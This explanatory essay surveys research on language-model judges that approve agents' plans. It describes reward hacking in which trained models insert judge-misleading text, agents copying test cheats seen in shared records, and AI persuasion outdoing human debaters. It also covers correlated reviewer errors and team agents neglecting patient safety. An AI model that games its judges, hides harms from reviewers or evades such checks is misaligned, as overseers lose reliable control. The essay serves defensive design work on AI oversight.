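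Turner was writing about what a planner wants, and said that rewarding a system during training needn't make it want the reward. Experiments on training therefore don't directly test Turner's claim about motives, but they do test the broader worry that selecting strongly for a judge's approval produces things the judge wrongly rates as good.

### What happens when judges train models

This pattern is older than the use of language models as judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues measured it in reward models in 2023. As training against the reward model continued, the answers' quality, measured by a separate "gold" standard, first rose and then fell.

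Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether better judges avoid this. They treated a large model's scores, from 0 to 9, as correct. They used these scores, from gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train three other models to answer users' requests. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum of 9 from the judge that had trained them, but by then their scores from gpt-oss-120b had fallen. With bigger judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

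One model trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learned not to do what users asked and to add text that misled the judge into giving a high score. It did this in all 100 examples that the researchers inspected. Until they read the outputs, judges that reasoned had seemed to solve the problem, because the trained models' scores from the large model kept rising. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to target it. On a separate creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

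This is fairly strong evidence for Turner's view that a judge can be smarter than the system it judges and still be exploited by it. The small model didn't need to understand the judges or have goals of its own, because trial and error was enough. The result also shows that checking one judge with another is risky, since the judge used as a stand-in for the truth had the same weakness.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted the results of training with it. In Liu and colleagues' study, a judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the large model slightly more than one of the reasoning judges did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the model trained with it did much worse by the large model's standard. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, likewise found that training exploited the more accurate of two judges more often (accuracy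 0.979 against 0.933).

A more accurate judge can still help a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, each with a checklist for the judge to apply. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the checklist items newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three members of a panel of more advanced models, which were not used in training. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise.

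But the strong judge's checklist was also a problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the checklist weight rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material usually raised the score. A judge of plans could go wrong in the same way if its criteria reward freeing space and keeping the server running but omit the audit trail.

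*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar split and traced part of it to the way points were added up. A model with 4 billion parameters raised its checklist score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria written by physicians and held back from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Each checklist item earned a fixed number of points, so the model could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with easier items. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance came only after more than 2,000 characters. The researchers then grouped related items so that a group counted only if the answer satisfied all of them and avoided a specified failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1. For a gate, this suggests treating an irreversible loss as grounds for refusal, so that a plan can't make up for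 it with smaller benefits.

Training against a judge doesn't always end this way. In the same study, two other language models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a checklist, and on writing tasks they preferred the trained model's answers almost every time. The writing may have improved, but given Liu and colleagues' result on creative writing, a comparison made by people would be more convincing.

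In all of these experiments, the judge evaluated answers to questions, not plans. Most used fairly small models and relied on other models' verdicts as the main measure of quality. The experiments show that exploitation happens readily under training, but not how often it would happen when a judge screens a capable agent's plans.

### Cheating after a rejection

Selecting for high scores from the judge can exploit its mistakes even when nobody retrains the planner. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent after a change that matched the judge's phrasing but added nothing of substance.

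The judge was fooled in that case, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a judge can catch nearly every cheat and still not stop the cheating. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to cheat, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

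In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheat in a shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 also cheated. Their weights hadn't changed, so they were responding to what they had read. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission and that the record also supplies a method, so a rejection removes the permission but leaves the working code visible.

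The reviewer would presumably have caught most of the new cheats too. But each extra attempt is another chance for the reviewer to miss a harm, and a gate that returns rejected plans to a shared record may show other planners how to cheat. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected cheat would help. In a related experiment, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84.

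Another of Vaid's results roughly matches Turner's distinction. When agents working alone read one extra sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, although those agents believed they were part of a team. Drawing attention to how the system evaluates work seems to have been enough to make many agents aim to pass the evaluation.

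Models differed a great deal. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How much exploitation a gate has to withstand therefore depends partly on the planner.

### Asking a person instead

People can be exploited too, so having a person judge the plans instead of a language model would not necessarily solve the problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The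 AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

For someone reviewing plans, the most worrying result may be that participants were bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The effects mostly faded, and after five to ten months the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading does little to help a reviewer whose approval lets an agent act immediately.

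Unlike someone chatting about politics, a person reviewing a plan can look up whether the logs have a backup, ask a colleague, or wait until tomorrow, and the planner may not be trying to persuade anybody. The AI in the study also lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed. A company could use a similar defence by having its reviewers read a short outcome description from a separate predictor and keeping the planner's own arguments from them, as Anthropic does for its automated judge.

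### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer plans. In the model with rare enormous errors, the highest-scoring of 100 plans has an average value of about 1.7, while the highest-scoring of 10,000 is worth almost nothing on average. Another option is to compare many plans but choose at random among those with the highest scores. Choosing from the top 100 of 10,000 plans gives an average value of about 1.8, because only about five of those 100 are there because of an enormous error.

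Turner discusses this approach, known as *quantilization*, and asks where the pool of plans would come from and how anyone would choose the cutoff. Both questions are fair because most of the top 100 might be bad if the planner has already learned to please the judge. A 5 percent chance of picking an overrated plan is also far too high if such a plan could be disastrous.

A designer can also treat a very high score as a warning. In the same model, a plan that scores 7 is about 85 percent likely to be one of the judge's enormous mistakes, so the gate could send it to a person. This works only if enormous mistakes produce unusual scores. The judges in Liu and colleagues' study couldn't give more than 9, and on such a scale an excellent answer and a successful trick can get the same score.

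Developers often try to keep a model's behavior familiar by adding a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs diverge from the original model's. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent exploitation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the lost quality only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. A penalty on unfamiliar plans might work better at a gate, where refusing an odd plan does less harm than halting training, but these experiments didn't test that.

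*Rubric Dropout* tries to make the judge harder to exploit by hiding some of its criteria during training. A more thorough remedy is to keep the judge out of training. FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high when a helper model supplies the training reward, and as low to medium when the helper only tests the finished system. In the second case, the planner gets no reward for fooling the helper and can't improve by trial and error against it. These ratings are FAR.AI's estimates, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why an independent check is useful. On a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge performed best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of the run, so anyone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

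Developers can still put some optimization pressure on the independent check. FAR.AI points out that they may use it to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings. If a company trains ten planners and releases the one that the check rates highest, that planner's rating will tend to be too high. The company would need another check that played no part in the choice to find out how good the planner is.

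## The proposal to use the model as one reviewer among several

A judge that sometimes approves a harmful plan can still be useful if another part of the system catches its mistakes. Eric Drexler and Seth Herd have both argued that developers therefore don't need a judge they fully trust. Developers would instead split the work among several models and leave the important decisions to people. This only works if the planner isn't optimizing for the reviewers' approval and the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes.

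### Drexler's separation of roles

Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed approval models in 2019 as one component of a larger system. Such a model would supply common-sense defaults, which human advice could correct. Developers could find its mistakes by challenging the public to "fool the AI" with imaginative cases, then train the model on the cases that fooled it. Drexler thought that deciding what people would approve of might be fairly easy for a self-driving car but intractable for plans with broad effects on human affairs.

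In 2023 Drexler extended the idea to language models and called the result an *open agency*. Some models propose different plans, others criticize them, and people choose one. Other systems then carry it out within a fixed budget and schedule. A single model could fill all the AI roles under different prompts. Plans pass between roles in a readable form, and Drexler considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

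In *Role Architectures*, another essay from 2023, Drexler adds that no single proposal, evaluation or action should have high stakes. The system carries out a plan in small steps that people can review and revise, so it can tolerate models that occasionally make serious mistakes. For example, the agent on the server with the full disk could move the old logs to cheap storage for a month before deleting them, which would give somebody time to notice if a reviewer had wrongly approved the plan.

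Drexler had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people have time to compare plans. Nobody has that time when an agent runs hundreds of commands an hour. Herd's proposal suits this case better because it involves a person only when an automated review finds enough risk.

### Herd's fresh reviewer

Herd, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that before an agent acts, its software should call a fresh instance of a language model, given the plan but none of the discussion that led to it. The software sends this instance prepared questions, such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other fresh instances estimate how likely each side effect is, and ordinary code averages their answers. If a possible harm is severe and likely enough to pass a threshold, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person.

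Suppose one instance suggests that deleting the logs could destroy evidence of a break-in, and three others put the chance at 20, 30 and 40 percent. If the threshold for that kind of harm is 10 percent, the owner gets a message before any logs are deleted.

Herd compares this review to bringing a newcomer into a committee to review each plan. The newcomer hasn't sat through the committee's discussions, so only the plan itself can sway them, but a phrase in it like "this very safe and beneficial plan" could still bias their judgment. Herd thinks developers would adopt the review willingly, since the same step can check whether a plan will work. But he doesn't think the review is reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised, and he would combine it with outside review and other safety measures.

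### Would the planner still aim at approval?

Turner objected that a planner rewarded for approval will search for the judge's mistakes. Drexler and Herd both try to avoid this by ensuring that the planner gains nothing from a favorable verdict.

Drexler's argument is about how developers train an AI adviser. Let q be the probability that a client follows the advice, V the value of the outcome if they do, and V₀ the value if they don't. An adviser trained to produce good results maximizes

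qV + (1 − q)V₀.

Whenever V is greater than V₀, the adviser can increase this total by increasing q, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the benefits and play down the risks. Developers can instead train the adviser to maximize V alone, the value of the outcome *given* that the client follows the advice. This objective doesn't depend on q, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading anyone.

But somebody still has to measure V during training. If a judge does this by reading predicted outcomes, the adviser gains from any plan that the judge overrates. Drexler's method therefore protects the client from manipulation, but the adviser can still exploit the judge's errors. Drexler also warns that competition may favor systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice. *Role Architectures* compares AI systems to domesticated species, which include harmful plants such as tobacco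 as well as useful ones such as corn.

In Herd's design, the review decides only whether the agent acts. Nobody retrains the planner on the verdicts, so it can't learn through training which plans fool the reviewer. One reader doubted that this would last, because training the agent's planning by trial and error is an obvious way to make it more capable. Herd agreed that developers might do this and hoped they wouldn't. The reader suggested training the planner first and adding the reviewer only afterward, which would at least keep the verdicts out of the reward.

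Some searching would remain even then. An agent that revises a rejected plan with the reviewer's objections in its prompt might remove the harm, or might just stop mentioning it. Herd also concedes that developers will want a cheap review that doesn't veto too many plans, so they may choose a lenient one.

A critic of the open agency model objected that choosing among finished plans conveys little information. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys about 32 bits, since 2³² is roughly 4.3 billion, while a written plan may run to thousands of bytes. The critic suggested comparing two plans at a time and feeding each preference back to the planner, which would convey about two billion bits over the same number of plans. That would give people much more influence over the plans, but it would also give the planner far more information about the mistakes people make. Choosing among finished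 plans is safer in this respect, but it isn't safe in general. In the earlier model with rare enormous errors, picking the best of 10,000 plans, which conveys only about 13 bits, removed nearly all the benefit of searching.

Dividing a system into roles doesn't by itself stop a planner from exploiting its reviewers. Developers also have to keep the verdicts out of training and limit how often the planner can try again.

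### Is a fresh instance independent?

There is good evidence for starting the reviewer in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a conversation where the model had apparently taken the action itself or in a new one where the user presented it. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when they had apparently taken it themselves. In one coding test, a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a planted unsafe instruction.

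Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. Moving the action to a new conversation, as Herd's design does, mostly removed it. Developers could easily miss the bias because they often test a judge on actions that another model produced, and the bias was often weak or absent in those cases.

A new conversation doesn't remove every bias, however. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Good writing can't explain this, because all the judges ranked the same answers.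 Showing the models' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding who wrote a plan is unlikely to help much. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested language models as judges, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. The bias was largest for GPT-5 on coding tests, where it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing answers, although it judged 97 percent of the criteria correctly overall. A few judges showed no such bias. The bias was stronger when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time,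 which favors using a model as a gate over using it to rank. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

These experiments used answers and code rather than plans, but they are a good reason not to have a model review its own plans. A model from another developer could review them instead, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

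### When two reviewers miss the same plan

Suppose either of two reviewers can block a plan, so that a harmful plan gets through only if both miss it. If each reviewer misses a harmful plan with probability p, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, a miss by one reviewer says nothing about the other. When ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same plans. The table shows what happens if each reviewer misses 5 percent of harmful plans.

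| Correlation (ρ) | Harmful plans both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

The second reviewer reduces missed harms by a factor of 20 if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, but only by about half if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Adding the second reviewer also adds false alarms, because either reviewer can block an acceptable plan. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of acceptable plans, together they reject 9.75 percent when their mistakes are independent and about 7.4 percent with a correlation of 0.5.

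A developer can estimate the correlation by giving both reviewers the same 1,000 harmful plans. If each misses 50, independent reviewers would share two or three misses, while reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would share about 26.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and it was 0.44 on a separate test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. If missed harms were correlated at 0.39, two reviewers that each miss 5 percent of harms would miss about 2.1 percent of them in common.

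Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to. For k judges with average correlation ρ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On every test, the best single judge did about as well as a majority vote of all nine, or better.

A gate can be stricter than a majority vote by letting any single reviewer block a plan. Drexler relied on a similar idea when arguing that any one of several diverse critics could expose AI systems colluding to deceive people. But models can make the same mistakes without colluding. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

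Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. But even where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Choosing reviewers from different developers helped only a little. Models from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in much larger collections of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random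 guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The researchers had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. As models improve, each reviewer will probably miss fewer harmful plans, but a second reviewer may catch a smaller share of the plans the first one misses.

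The outcome predictors can share mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation measures the size and direction of forecasting errors, so it can't be used directly in the formula for missed harms. But it suggests that three models asked what deleting the logs would do may all make the same wrong forecast.

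Reviewers who read the same outcome description will also lack the same information if it leaves something out, even if they come from different developers. Giving them different information may therefore help more than using models from different developers. One could read the forecast while another looks at the command and the list of files it would delete. Including a person could also add independence, since Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth about twice as many independent judges as the panel of models.

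None of these studies measured missed harms in agents' plans, where the correlation could be higher or lower. It could be much higher if the planner has learned to fool one reviewer, because the same trick may work on the others, as it did in Liu and colleagues' study.

### Reviewers in a team of agents

Even reviewers with different weaknesses have to look for a problem and act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety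 to give up. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished software caught.

The researchers tested five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' average safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agents'. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 1 and 5 points for the other two. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't infer how safely a team will act from how safely its model acts alone.

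Adding reviewers didn't reliably close these gaps, even when the prompts told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. A coder couldn't finish a piece of work until the reviewer approved it. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models.

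In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, the researchers estimated that a safety lead alone raised the score by 26 points over an ordinary team, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The effect of the specification alone was inconsistent across models. In a separate test on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead from outside the usual chain of command scored better on ethics than a single agent.

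The researchers attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, agents in ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams on that task, and for less of it on the news task. The specification hardly changed these behaviors, and seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious when writing their own parts.

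An open agency could have the same problem, because each part has a limited job. On the server, the planner might leave protecting the audit trail to the reviewer, while the reviewer checks only whether the command will free enough space. A gate lets its judge stop a plan, but the safety lead in these experiments could also inspect, run and repair the whole system, which a judge that reads two sentences about the outcome cannot do.

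The researchers tested only Claude models, and their reviewers checked software, not plans an agent was about to carry out. Still, a developer who adds reviewers would do well to assign one to review the whole outcome and let it examine more than the description it receives.

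## The proposal to replace the general-purpose model with a trained predictor of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants to replace the model that judges outcomes instead of adding more reviewers. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build a *Scientist AI*, a model trained only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Used as a gate, it would estimate the probability that an action causes a specified harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Guardrails such as SAFEPRED already forecast harm, but they use general-purpose models, which Bengio thinks learn the wrong thing in training.

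### Learning to imitate and to please

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that pretraining and training on human feedback can both give a model goals that nobody intended, because the model may copy human drives or try to win approval. It may only flatter people, but it could also deceive them or resist being shut down. A judge with such goals might approve deleting a server's logs because the owner plainly wants the disk fixed.

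Bensinger asked how anyone would know that a very capable system was being honest. Bengio's answer is to train a judge that has nothing to gain from a false answer. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compared such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

Chatbots are known to flatter users, but LawZero does not estimate how many bad verdicts this causes. A judge can also approve a harmful plan because it knows too little about servers, and an honest judge that knew as little would make the same mistake.

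### Separating a claim from a fact

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The design's main component, the *Predictor*, takes a statement y and context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this estimate towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability you get by starting with a broad set of theories about the world and updating their weights on all the data.

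Before training, software rewrites most sentences in the sources as records of who said them and when. For example, a claim from the Flat Earth Society's website becomes a record that the society made the claim, which is true even though the claim is false. The software enters only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements as facts.

On the server, an administrator's message that the old logs are archived would be recorded as "The administrator wrote on 3 March that the old logs are archived." To explain why the message was written, the system must also consider whether it is true. The administrator may have written it because the archive works, or because they assumed it did without checking. A developer could then ask the Predictor both whether the administrator would say that the logs are archived and whether they *are* archived, and get two different probabilities.

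Outside science and mathematics, the training data contain few confirmed facts, so the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it not to, because one fact can explain what many people say more simply than a separate explanation for each person. They present this as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by asking the Predictor about the same claim in both forms. I expect the assumption to be weakest for mistakes that nearly everybody makes, because a shared mistake can look a lot like a shared observation in the data.

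### Training that ignores an answer's effects

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. The Predictor's score depends only on a fixed set of data, and developers are not allowed to choose between saved versions by checking which did better in use. If an answer later contributes to a server failure, the failure can enter the data for a future training run as an ordinary record.

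This rules out rewarding the Predictor for forecasts that come true after release, because a forecast can change the event it is about. The paper illustrates this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right is whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so the Predictor could steer the number by choosing which one to announce.

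Let b(z) be the announced probability that the number steps right from z, minus 1/2. Left and right are mirror images here, so a Predictor that satisfies consequence invariance must have b(−z) = −b(z). To steer the number to 5, the Predictor would have to push right at both −3 and 3, which breaks this rule. Steering to 0 doesn't break it, so the protection depends on which symmetries a situation has.

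Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

If randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice.

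They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1 percent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and real errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that old files are always safe to delete could miss thousands of harms at once. The paper concedes that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the training score. The theorem also helps little with the server, where one wrong answer is enough to lose the logs.

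### What the guardrail compares

The Predictor has no goal of its own, so ordinary code around it has to decide what to block. The code asks for the probability of a harm H if the system releases an output, and again if it withholds the output. It converts both into log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the output if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ m,

where m is a margin that the designers choose.

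Suppose the probability of harm is 0.0085 if the agent deletes the logs and 0.002 if it does nothing. Deletion then raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.45, which makes the odds 4.3 times as high. With m = 0.69, the guardrail allows the odds to roughly double, so it refuses the deletion. But it would allow an action that raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.31, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.05, even though this adds more risk in absolute terms. The rule is therefore more permissive on a server where the risk of harm is already higher.

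It also assumes that withholding an answer or action is the cautious choice. That is usually reasonable when the model is answering a question, but a server with a full disk may crash if an agent does nothing. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a safe default action. They add that many small increases in risk can add up, so a sequence of actions can be unsafe even if each action passes its check.

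### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

A single probability can hide a disagreement between theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom, nobody knows which, has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averages its estimates of the risk, the others can outvote the member who is right, but if it uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the risk. The researchers likewise take the highest estimate among theories weighted by how well they fit the data, ignoring those that have become too implausible.

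Suppose there are three theories about the archive of the server's logs.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm if the agent deletes the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The archive is complete | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| The archive is missing a few files | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| The archive stopped working months ago | 0.01 | 0.4 |

The average probability of harm is

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.39 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0085.

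A gate that blocks any action with a predicted risk above 1 percent would allow the deletion. But if the archive has stopped working, the real risk is 40 percent, about 47 times the average.

The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α (a number between 0 and 1) times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The broken-archive theory comes last, so the combined weight is 1 and the method keeps the theory only if α ≤ 0.01. With α = 0.05, the method drops it, and the highest remaining estimate is 0.01, which just passes the gate. With α = 0.005, the method keeps it, and the highest estimate is 0.4, which does not pass.

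A theorem in the paper helps the designer choose α. Let p₀ be the probability of the true theory before any data. If α < δp₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never drops the true theory, however much data arrives, and so never underestimates the risk. If the three theories started out equally likely, a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below 0.0167, so the designer can still choose an α that drops the broken-archive theory. A 99 percent guarantee requires α to be below 0.0033, which forces the method to keep that theory. Raising the guarantee from 95 to 99 percent can therefore multiply the estimated risk by 40.

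The paper has another version for data that arrive independently from an unchanging source. This version uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. The products are 0.0006, 0.0039 and 0.0040, the largest being the broken-archive theory's, so the estimate is again 0.4. If that theory's weight had been 0.0097 instead of 0.01, the estimate would have been 0.01. This version is guaranteed to work only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

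### The price of caution

If the archive is in fact complete, a risk estimate of 0.4 is 400 times too high. Almost any command is dangerous under some unlikely theory, so a gate that gives substantial weight to every such theory will block nearly everything, and its owner will probably turn it off.

More evidence can lower the estimate. Suppose the agent opens the archive and finds the January files intact. The other two theories make this certain, but it has only a 1 percent chance if the archive stopped working. The weight of the broken-archive theory therefore falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001. Even with α = 0.003, the method now drops that theory, and the estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.01. Caution therefore hinders the agent much more when the only way to find out is to act than when it can check safely.

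Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent's goal was to get high payouts, but a payout above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the game. There were 1,024 possible patterns of payouts, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 percent guarantee would require α below 0.00005. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns with each guardrail.

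When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious method to a simple average, at least where the computer can calculate the average exactly.

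Even a guardrail that was given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 percent risk per action. If every action carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

### What the guarantees leave out

Both papers assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. If the company's billing program reads the old logs and none of the three theories includes this, no choice of α will reveal the danger. The 2026 paper tries to avoid the problem by allowing any theory that someone could write in words, mathematics or code. But no computer can search through all of these, so the system could still miss the true theory and fail to detect the danger. The 2024 paper lists finding a suitably cautious theory quickly as an open problem.

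The 2026 argument also doesn't cover errors caused by a lack of data, because it measures safety against the Bayesian posterior, not against what actually happens. If the available data support a risk of 0.0085 and the guardrail allows the deletion, the Predictor has worked as intended even if the company loses its logs.

The data may also omit some harms because nobody recorded them. The 2024 paper contrasts a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody *records* harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails. Deleting the logs could cause this failure, because the data would then show no break-in. With a small enough α, the cautious method keeps both theories, so it can treat tampering with the records as a harm before any tampering has happened.

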